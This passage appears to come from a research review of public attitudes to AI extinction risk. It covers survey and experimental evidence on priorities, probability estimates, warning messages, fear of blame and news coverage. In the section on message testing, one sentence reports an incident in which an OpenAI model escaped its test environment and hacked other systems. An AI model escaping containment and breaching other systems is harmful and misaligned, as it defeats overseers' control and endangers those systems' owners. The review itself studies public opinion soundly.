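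People often don't follow expected value, even with their own money. According to *Valuing insurance against small probability risks* (2024), far fewer people insure against rare, severe losses than against common, mild ones, and some researchers think people confuse a low probability with zero. People will also pay much less to insure against losses that strike many people at once than against losses that strike individuals separately. Extinction is the extreme case of a rare loss that strikes everyone together, although people can't buy insurance against it.

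### Two attempts to change people's priorities

If people decide how much priority to give to preventing extinction by comparing its likelihood with a threshold, lowering the threshold should raise the priority. Coleman and colleagues tested this with 1,000 Americans in January 2023. They first asked a randomly chosen half how likely a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million would have to be to become the top priority. They then asked all the participants the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in the world.

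The city question was meant to make people notice how much worse extinction would be, and it lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. That is still far higher than expected-value reasoning would suggest. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so someone who counts expected deaths and sets a threshold of 40% for the city should set one of 0.005% for the world.

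Participants then rated whether limited resources should go to preventing extinction or to each of five current problems, such as healthcare and homelessness, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current problem) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction). The average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a negligible difference (d = 0.07) that could be due to chance.

Coleman and colleagues concluded that people do not mainly base their priorities on these likelihoods and thresholds. That may be right, but the experiment was a weaker test than it looks. The share of people whose threshold exceeded their own estimate fell only from 75% to 63%, so the city question changed which was higher for only about 12 people in 100. If each of them had moved a full point towards preventing extinction, the average would have risen by 0.12, close to the observed 0.10. The margin of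 error, roughly −0.07 to 0.27, includes both that increase and zero.

The other experiment, run in March 2023 with 568 Americans, tried to teach the reasoning directly. Some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to estimate the chance and the size of a harm and multiply the two. In one example, an unlikely volcanic eruption threatened enough lives to justify the cost of preparing for it. Of these participants, 85% got at least two of three practice problems right, and the researchers then told them to apply the method to the remaining questions.

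The training barely changed the median threshold (22% without it, 20% with it) or the average priority (−0.68 and −0.69), but it lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%. As a result, 77% of the trained people thought extinction too unlikely to be the top priority, compared with 61% of the untrained, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The researchers suggest that people could not apply the lesson to extinction, that they already reasoned in roughly this way, or that their priorities are relatively fixed. Working through the example of an unlikely volcanic eruption may also have led people to give smaller numbers for unlikely events.

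Comparing the experiments suggests that people's priorities are not fixed. The untrained group in March clearly put current problems first (−0.68), but the January group that did not see the city question leaned towards preventing extinction (0.54). The five problems and the scale were the same, and the 1.2-point gap is far larger than the effect of any of the researchers' interventions. The gap may partly reflect who took part, because the researchers recruited the groups separately. Another possible reason is that the January group had just pictured a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, while the March group had been thinking about probabilities.

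### Whether people think anything can be done

Coleman and colleagues' results make general fatalism about extinction unlikely, although some theories about fear and avoidance suggest that people might rank extinction low because they feel powerless to prevent it. In the 2022 survey, 92% of Americans said humanity could take actions that would reduce the risk at least slightly. That is easy to accept, but in the training experiment people also leaned towards agreeing that society could reduce the risk "meaningfully", averaging 4.9 on a seven-point scale.

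Respondents to the 2024 survey rated how much different groups could meaningfully reduce the risk if they wanted to, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (to a large extent). Governments averaged 5.78, companies 4.87, social movements 3.99 and typical citizens 3.04. Witte thought that people who believe an effective response exists, but that they can't carry it out themselves, would manage their fear instead of the danger. The ratings resemble that combination of beliefs, which could explain why someone who worries about extinction never writes a letter about it.

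Feeling powerless is a poorer explanation of the rankings. People were judging what society should prioritise, and they thought governments were well able to help, so their own lack of influence gave them no reason to put extinction below homelessness. Powerlessness could still matter indirectly if people think that governments could act but never will, that nobody knows which actions would work, or that extinction will come eventually whatever anyone does. Coleman and colleagues did not examine these beliefs. The averages also can't show whether the people who felt least able to help were the ones who ranked extinction last.

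These studies all concerned extinction in general. Someone who knows that governments have negotiated limits on nuclear weapons may be less confident that governments can control an AI that no one has built yet.

### Whether extinction is worse than near-extinction

Arguments for making it a priority to prevent extinction often depend on the value of the future that would be lost. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the opposite, because only the war that kills everyone would end human history.

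Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, in studies with 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. They replaced war with an unspecified catastrophe, and 99% with 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and total extinction. The researchers asked everyone who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. They counted people who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

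Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder that survivors could have a long future. In a fourth, humanity would otherwise have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The researchers also gave two of the versions to people who said that reducing existential risk was their most important cause.

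| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Promise of an excellent future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Only about a fifth of the public found extinction uniquely bad in the original version, as Parfit expected. Schubert and colleagues attribute this to sympathy for the victims. Someone who counts deaths will think that going from no deaths to 80% dead is worse than going from 80% to 100%, because it kills four times as many. Replacing people with zebras, or killing with sterilisation, weakens that sympathy, and in both versions more people judged by what would be lost permanently. In the American sample, however, the effect of sterilisation was small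 enough that it could have been due to chance.

The reminder may have worked partly because it told people what to think about, in bold type, just before they answered. Schubert and colleagues suggest that people might come to find extinction uniquely bad if they reflected more carefully. People who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were somewhat more likely to find it uniquely bad, but this evidence is suggestive at most. The effect of describing an excellent future also supports a different explanation, that people disagree with Parfit because they don't expect the future to be wonderful. In another of the studies, Americans expected the future to be only slightly better than the present, and those who expected a better future thought extinction worse (r = 0.51).

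People can find extinction no worse in kind than near-extinction and still care about preventing it. The 183 Americans in that study felt strongly that extinction should be prevented (6.0 out of 7), and 78% called it bad. They also leaned towards saying that funding work against it was more important than funding areas such as education and health care (5.4 out of 7), which is nearly the reverse of the ranking in Coleman and colleagues' survey. The results apparently differ because the study of 183 Americans compared extinction with "other areas" as a group, while Coleman and colleagues listed it beside homelessness and poverty.

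The results suggest that many people would object to an AGI disaster that killed most of humanity about as strongly as to one that killed everyone. Arguments about trillions of future lives will mean little to them unless they already care about those lives and expect them to be good.

### Estimates for AI and why they are unstable

The best-known comparison of public and expert estimates for AI comes from a forecasting tournament that the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues ran in 2022. Mandel reports that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts, 0.38% among superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on short-range predictions), and 2% among 912 college graduates surveyed separately. The superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear technology to cause extinction, and the AI experts' estimate for AI was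 also about five times the nuclear experts' estimate for nuclear technology.

Mandel contrasts this agreement between the public and the experts with nuclear disasters, which the public has tended to fear much more than experts do. But the public's 2% estimate depended heavily on how the question was asked. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger described a follow-up survey that gave the same people examples of rare events, such as the chance of about one in 300,000 of dying from a lightning strike, and asked for answers as "1 in X" instead of as percentages. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

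The lower figure is not necessarily the public's real opinion. When the researchers removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They seem to have been using whichever number was lowest to mean "very unlikely". Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who presented herself as an optimist about whether AI would cause extinction but put the chance at about 15%.

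Karger suspects that most people have no feel for the difference between one in 10,000 and one in a million, because everyday events are much more common. In the interview, the host, Luisa Rodriguez, guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After learning the figure for lightning, Rodriguez changed the guess to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000. So examples can improve an estimate, but nobody can tell whether the lightning example made people's estimates for AI more accurate or only lower, because the true risk from AI can't be looked up as the risk from stings can.

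The answer format also affects what a survey can measure. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies for chances below 1%, which are awkward to write as percentages, but warns that people may mistake "1 in 700" for a larger risk than "1 in 500". The survey in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) used a slider that moved in steps of 1%, so anyone who thought the chance of extinction from AI was one in 10,000 had to answer either zero or 1%, which is a hundred times too high. Answers in words avoid this problem but are vaguer. In a Politico poll described in Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, 17% of Americans thought AI was "almost certain" to cause extinction, but the poll doesn't show what probability they had in mind.

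Even when a survey asks for a percentage, the public's apparent view depends on which figure is reported. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%. Estimates can also change within an evening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, at a Harvard event in March 2026, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from around 50% before the discussion to 70% after it. The audience had chosen to attend, and the question assumed that AI development would continue unimpeded.

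Experts' estimates are steadier, but not necessarily accurate. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that specialists and superforecasters did little to change each other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The researchers thought this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed. When Karger gave the interview, the researchers had not tried the lightning example on either group, so nobody knew whether their estimates would also have fallen sharply.

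In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* survey covered somewhat different outcomes. One was a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Another was a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median estimate for this was 35% among the public, 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, who had been the least worried group about extinction in 2022.

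This instability affects how to interpret the gap between likelihood and priority. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, but would make preventing it the top priority only at 30%, seems to accept an appalling risk. But if they use "5%" to mean "possible but unlikely" and "30%" to mean "a serious prospect", they are only saying that unlikely dangers should not come first. That may still be a mistake when the stakes are this high, but it is a more ordinary one. Karger suggested that groups whose estimates differ tenfold might still agree on particular policies, such as making AI companies liable for harm. Asking people about those policies, including their downsides, would avoid relying on a probability that few of them can judge.

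## Experiments on what warnings do to concern

People who warn about extinction from AI hope to increase public concern. Some critics worry that thinking about extinction will make people care less about the harm AI does now. Researchers have tested both ideas by having people read, hear or write something and then asking for their opinions. Warnings often raise people's estimates of the danger, though seldom by much, and researchers rarely check whether the change lasts.

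### The charge that extinction talk is a distraction

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, which replies to the editorial, also quotes critics in the *Washington Post* who thought that claims of an AI catastrophe sounded more like religion than research. That year Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* for concentrating on the harm AI already causes. They complained that too much AI research comes from companies or from academics who depend on industry money.

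The charge has a psychological version, the finite pool of worry, which the psychologist Elke Weber applied to climate change in 2006. It holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one danger leaves less for others. If that is right, people who start to worry about superintelligence should become less worried about biased hiring software. Evidence from another pair of dangers supports the idea only partly. Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues found that as people's attention to Covid-19 rose during the pandemic, their attention to climate change fell, but their worry about it did not.

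The charge also applies to institutions, because a minister who has one afternoon for AI may spend it on extinction and never get to privacy, whatever voters feel. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps, one of which is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI. A critic has to show that hype and investment increased, that talk of extinction caused the increase, and that present harms then got less attention. The cause could easily run the other way, since ChatGPT may have attracted the investment, and faster development may then have made people worry about extinction.

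Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the version about individuals in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Participants in three groups read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its present harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in writing style.

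Participants then rated each risk and benefit in up to three ways: how capable AI was of causing it, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. The corrected P value allows for the number of tests, because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

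| What people rated | When, and on what scale | Change after extinction headlines | Corrected P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
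| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of its range. If warnings about catastrophe distracted people from AI's present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven rose and one fell, although only the February increase remained statistically significant after the correction.

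The exception fits poorly with the paper's title. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed the corrected significance threshold. The June experiment measured the same thing and found a small rise. The margin of error, calculated from the P value, runs from about −0.18 to 0.40, so a fall as large as May's is very unlikely among the June participants. The June result deserves more weight because the sample was larger and each person rated every statement, rather than only one of each kind as in May. But half of the May sample was British and the June sample was entirely American, and nobody has ruled out that the effect differs between the two countries.

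It is less clear whether the experiments tested the finite pool of worry, because that idea concerns an emotion and the questions were about capability, likelihood and impact. A person could stop worrying about biased AI decisions while still believing that they happen. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a summary for the public, quotes Gilardi as saying that respondents are "much more worried" about present risks, but respondents actually rated those harms as more likely and AI as more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of existential and present harms about equally, which is hard to take literally because it would make human extinction no more significant than misinformation. People may have given extinction a lower impact rating because they didn't believe it would happen, or given a high rating to anything that sounded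 bad.

Five headlines on one occasion are also much less exposure than years of news coverage, and the experiments don't show how warnings affect ministers and foundations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. There is some testimony on that question but no experiment. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who once made the distraction argument, has since withdrawn it, partly because campaigners on present harms and campaigners on extinction have often benefited from each other's work since 2023.

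### Asking people to choose between messages

Even if warnings about extinction do no damage, they may be a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues, who thought campaigners should talk about nearer harms, tested this on 1,063 American adults on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They compared the messages using maximum difference scaling, a polling method in which people choose between messages instead of rating each one.

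Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and asked for the most and least compelling. Each person therefore saw a given message about three times, alongside different messages. A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as least compelling from the number of times they chose it as most compelling, then divide by the number of times it appeared. Scores run from −1 to +1, and a message chosen equally often as most and least compelling scores zero.

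The method can separate messages that ordinary ratings don't, because people asked to rate 18 messages about dangers to children, jobs and so on will often give nearly all of them high marks. But a forced choice also loses information. Suppose Ruth, the invented bus dispatcher, and Owen, an invented retired electrician, see the same four messages, and we know how likely each message is to make each of them sign a petition.

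| Message about | Ruth's chance of signing | Owen's chance of signing |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 80% | 4% |
| Children | 75% | 3% |
| Inequality | 70% | 2% |
| Extinction | 65% | 1% |

Ruth and Owen both choose jobs as the best message and extinction as the worst, so jobs scores +1 and extinction −1. Yet the extinction message would probably persuade Ruth to sign, and no message is likely to persuade Owen. A theme can come last in such a test because it doesn't move people or because the other themes move them even more.

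In the actual test, jobs had the highest average score, children also scored well, and existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth out of six. The three messages about children got similar scores, which suggests that the subject appealed to people regardless of phrasing. The mental health average was pulled down by one message, in which a chatbot is a good therapist until it makes the speaker doubt what is real. Without that message, the average was about zero. With only three messages per theme, one poorly worded message can lower a theme's rank, so the extinction messages might also have done better with different wording, though they would have needed much higher scores to rank well.

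The ranking offers little support for one of Trippenbach and colleagues' explanations for it, that people recoil from reminders of death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which involve death on an enormous scale, were received modestly well. In the researchers' focus groups, people who talked about children kept returning to teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. People have heard of cases involving these themes but not of extinction by AI, which fits the researchers' other argument, about dangers that nobody has experienced.

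Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", but every group in their test saw messages and nobody had the chance to sign anything, so the test can't establish this. It supports the narrower claim that a campaigner who can send only one message should probably not choose extinction. Even the winning theme may not produce much action, because the focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter. The researchers also had a stake in the answer. Two of them work at Seismic, a campaigning organisation that had identified jobs and relationships as promising themes before the test.

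But a campaigner doesn't have to choose a single theme. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI. The story that worked across all four groups began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then turned to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophe. This order may avoid the problem that Trippenbach and colleagues identified, because listeners hear about familiar dangers before the unfamiliar one. But focus groups are small and have no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the order mattered or whether mentioning catastrophe added anything.

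### An evening at Harvard

A long discussion might raise concern even when a one-sentence warning does not. On 11 March 2026 about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% after.

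That 20-point jump in the median overstates the change. People picked one of seven ranges, and the analysis used the middle of each range, so even a small change in the middle person's estimate could move the median from the 40–60% range to the next one up and count as 20 points. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 went up and six went down.

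Newcomers moved the most:

| How much they had heard about the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern makes sense if people learned something, since those who already knew the arguments had less to learn. It also suggests that Soares's audience was not just being polite, because politeness would presumably affect the experts as well. But the last row covers only ten people, two of whom changed their minds. The survey also didn't ask people how much they had already heard until after the event, when those who had just been persuaded might well decide that they had known very little.

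The more serious problem is that everyone surveyed heard the talk. Without a group that answered the same questions before and after an unrelated lecture, there is no way to separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effect of answering twice, or of spending an hour among worried people. Kestin and Soares acknowledge in their paper that the audience may have felt some pressure to report a higher number, although the survey was anonymous. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because the audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title. Another 40 people completed the first survey but not the second, and if some of them left early because they were unimpressed, the remaining group would look more persuadable than the whole audience.

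Field's experiment with AI experts did have a comparison group, and it found a much smaller effect. The experts who read a warning became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and a dramatic account of the near future had about the same effect as a magazine article that never mentioned AGI. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each reading. With groups that small, the experiment would fail to detect a difference of 0.6 standard deviations between their final answers about half the time, and smaller differences more often. The result therefore doesn't rule out a moderate effect on experts, but it is in line with the Harvard table, in which concern changed least among the people who knew most.

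### Making a distant risk feel close

*The As-If Machine* describes a different approach to dangers that people have never experienced. Participants gave an AI system some details about their lives, and it wrote the beginning of a story in which a policy failure affected them personally. They then continued writing the story for six or seven minutes, and the system suggested the next few words whenever they paused.

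Both experiments were about risks other than AI. In the first, with 1,007 people, the story was about cuts to American science funding that had left the participant waiting 14 months for a specialist. The second, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Participants who didn't get a personal story either read one written by experts on the same subject or used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

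| Personal story compared with | Science funding: closeness | Science funding: attitudes | Satellites: closeness | Satellites: attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The figures are in standard deviations. A gain of 0.36 means the typical person who wrote a personal story felt closer to the risk than about 64% of those who read the experts' story, assuming the scores follow bell curves. The gains in closeness were almost the same for the two subjects, but attitudes changed much more towards satellite security than towards science funding, where they barely changed.

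The researchers suggest that people had already made up their minds about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years, and political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in people's views on it. This is reasonable, but the two subjects may differ in other ways, and the researchers changed the questions about attitudes between the experiments. The comparison for science funding was also not quite fair, because the experts' story was about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment. Unlike the personal stories, it was hopeful as well as being about somebody else.

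If the explanation is right, the effect of a personalised AGI scenario would depend on whether people already have firm opinions about AGI. People who have hardly thought about it might change their views easily. In the science funding experiment, the system had almost no effect on the attitudes of participants who already knew the subject fairly well, which again resembles the Harvard result.

A story about AGI would face a problem that one about satellites does not, because nobody can check what a superintelligence would do. Some participants were struck by how many everyday things, such as card payments, depend on satellites, a fact they could check. Even with satellites, implausibility was the most common complaint, and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Other participants became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy.

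Feeling close to a risk also doesn't show that the risk is real. The researchers acknowledge that a system like theirs could make an invented danger feel just as personal. They took all measurements immediately after the writing, and their Prolific participants may be more comfortable writing with AI than most people.

### Human-like language and a packet of bad news

Some critics blame fear of AI partly on words such as "thinks", "wants" and "decides", which may lead readers to imagine that a chatbot has a mind and so find it more frightening than a program. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording changes opinions. Between January and May 2026 they gave Americans seven or eight pages of ordinary explanatory articles, either about large language models or about the systems that recommend films and products.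 Half the participants read versions that often described the systems in human terms. The other half read the same articles with this language edited out, so that models "exhibit patterns" where they had "behaved".

It made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of evidence with Bayes factors, which express how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that something has no meaningful effect. Across the two technologies, the researchers had 13 measures, on questions such as who is responsible when AI does harm, whether humans will lose control of it and whether it will replace teachers. The evidence favoured "no effect" on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

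This is evidence against the idea that a few human-like verbs frighten people, but the articles were neutral in tone. Human-like words might still matter in a text about a hostile machine, where "the AI wants to survive" could have a larger effect than "the model thinks" does in an article on how chatbots work. Hou and colleagues also point out that effects might build up over years of reading.

To check that a single session could change anyone's mind at all, the researchers gave another group, 97 people in the final sample, articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. After reading them, people in this "Doomsday" condition viewed AI's effect on society less favourably. The Bayes factor for this change was about 147,000, which is very strong evidence of a real change. They also lost some confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37.

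The second of these changes is less certain. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading to avoid repetition, so some of the apparent change could come from the questions. The groups that read neutral articles answered the same two sets, but the researchers compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers. The evidence on loss of human control, the topic closest to AGI, was inconclusive. People can evidently come to dislike AI more after reading about catastrophe without becoming much surer that the catastrophe will happen.

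The Doomsday readers also used more human-like language when they described a chatbot conversation afterwards. The paper calls the evidence for this strong, but it reports a Bayes factor of 2.67 and elsewhere calls a factor of 2.89 weak, so either the number is a misprint or the evidence is weak.

### What it costs to give a warning

These experiments don't examine the decision to give a warning. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, argued that scientists who raise the alarm about a new technology risk disapproval both as doomsayers and for holding unconventional views. This matters most for dangers that are rare and hard to study, where wrongly dismissing a warning could do enormous harm.

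*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus appearing within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, but the money would be wasted if the virus never appeared. Those who would have to give the warning under their own names were less willing to do so than those who could give it anonymously (4.56 against 5.25 on a seven-point scale), and more afraid of being blamed (4.12 against 2.90). The prospect of blame made people more reluctant to warn, but even those who would be named leaned towards doing so.

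The reluctance is greater when the danger is unlikely. Another 539 Americans imagined knowing of a coming storm. For some it had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and for others a 99% chance of killing one million, so the expected number of deaths was about the same. People were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous when the storm was unlikely. This is because someone who warns of a 1% danger will look wrong 99 times out of 100, even if they are right about the odds.

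Caviola and colleagues also put the question to 500 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. They compared warnings about a severe but unlikely harm from AI with warnings about a likely but more moderate one, and described the two as equally important to prepare for. The researchers expected more criticism for warning about the unlikely harm (an average rating of 3.56) than about the likely one (2.96). This is better evidence than campaigners' stories about frightened colleagues, but it shows only what researchers expect, not how often they keep quiet or what happens to those who speak up.

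The fear of blame seems realistic. Even judges and lawyers thought a warning less justified when the danger failed to appear, although the person giving it had the same information either way. One remedy is to state the odds. When a predicted disaster didn't happen, people trusted the person who had predicted it more, and blamed them less, if that person had said at the time that it was unlikely. Campaigners who say flatly that AI will kill everyone give up this protection.

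Participants were also much more willing to warn if others already had, which is one reason open letters with many signatures may work. In a simulation, a few people who thought a danger very likely spoke first and made it easier for the rest to speak. If the same thing happens with AGI, the public will tend to hear first from people who think the danger most likely or who mind criticism least, and will hear less from the many researchers who put the chance at about 5%.

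Some fear of blame is probably useful because it discourages careless false alarms. Without it, experts could demand $10 billion on a hunch. The studies can't show how much fear is too much, because participants were told the odds and so couldn't raise a false alarm through carelessness.

### Warnings that come with something to do

According to Witte's model, a frightening message works best when it also convinces people that they can do something effective about the threat. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) applies the model to AI, but it develops a questionnaire for measuring how threatening people find AI, which can't show what happens when someone is given a way to cope. A literature search found no experiment that paired a warning about advanced AI with a message about what people could do, although one may exist.

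In a simple experiment, researchers could randomly give people a warning about AGI, a description of something useful they could do, both, or an unrelated article. If Witte is right, the warning alone should lead some people to turn down a further article on the subject, and the combination should produce the most action. For the results to be of much use, the researchers would have to record what people did, such as whether they wrote to a representative, and contact them again some weeks later.

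The message about what to do would be hard to write. A leaflet on vaccination can say that the injection is free and that it works. An honest leaflet on AGI could say that governments are considering laws and that letters from voters sometimes influence them, but not that those laws would keep a superintelligence under control. Participants might reasonably find the recommended response unconvincing because nobody knows whether it would succeed, and the experiment would then have tested a weak reassurance rather than Witte's theory.

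## Records of news coverage and web searches

Experiments can measure how reading five headlines changes people's opinions in one sitting, but most people pick up their ideas about AI from years of news. Researchers have used newspaper archives and search engine records from those years to work out when journalists wrote about losing control of AI, when members of the public searched for more information, and whether one led to the other.

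### Agenda-setting and the issue-attention cycle

Agenda-setting is the theory that the news media influence which issues people think about much more than what people think about them. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the most important issues. The voters' ranking was almost identical to a ranking of the issues by news coverage. Journalists might have been covering what voters already cared about, but an experiment published in 1982 supported the theory. Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder showed people a week of television news, and those whose broadcasts included extra stories about weaknesses in American defences came to see defence as a more important problem.

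The theory concerns salience and priority more than perceived likelihood. Steady coverage could bring AI to mind when a pollster asks about the country's problems without making anyone think extinction is more likely.

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that public attention rarely stays on one domestic problem for long, even if it is important and unsolved. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) sets out the five stages of this cycle of attention. The right-hand column of the table is a guess at how these stages might apply to AGI.

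| Stage | What it might look like for AGI |
|---|---|
| Pre-problem state | Specialists worry, but few other people have heard of the danger |
| Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm | A shocking event reaches the front page and politicians promise to deal with it |
| Realising the costs of progress | People learn that slowing AI down could mean losing useful products or falling behind another country |
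| Gradual decline of interest | People stop reading and editors move on |
| Post-problem state | Interest flares up now and then, and any new laws or agencies remain |

Downs thought that interest declines because some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and push the problem out of their minds, and others get bored. Pushing a problem out of mind is close to what Witte later called fear control.

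Concern can persist after attention falls. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern*, a review of a decade of American polls, found that pollution had largely disappeared from people's lists of the country's biggest problems, while support for protecting the environment had lasted. Institutions created during a period of attention can also outlast it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* found that activity in US government organisations peaked either at the height of public concern or just after it.

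The cycle is hard to disprove, because almost any graph of attention rises and then falls. AI may also fit it badly, because new models appear every few months and give journalists fresh events to report long after they would have run out of things to say about an older problem.

Together, the two theories suggest a loop in which coverage makes people concerned, they click on more stories, and editors see the numbers and commission more. When readers lose interest, editors commission fewer stories and concern falls. Researchers have studied how audiences respond to coverage far more than how editors respond to audiences.

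### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) collected every article the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and mid-2016, more than three million. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers rated how optimistic the paragraph was about AI and marked which hopes and fears from a list it mentioned.

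News coverage of AI was lowest in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Throughout the 30 years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988, when companies were failing to deliver what they had promised. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s.

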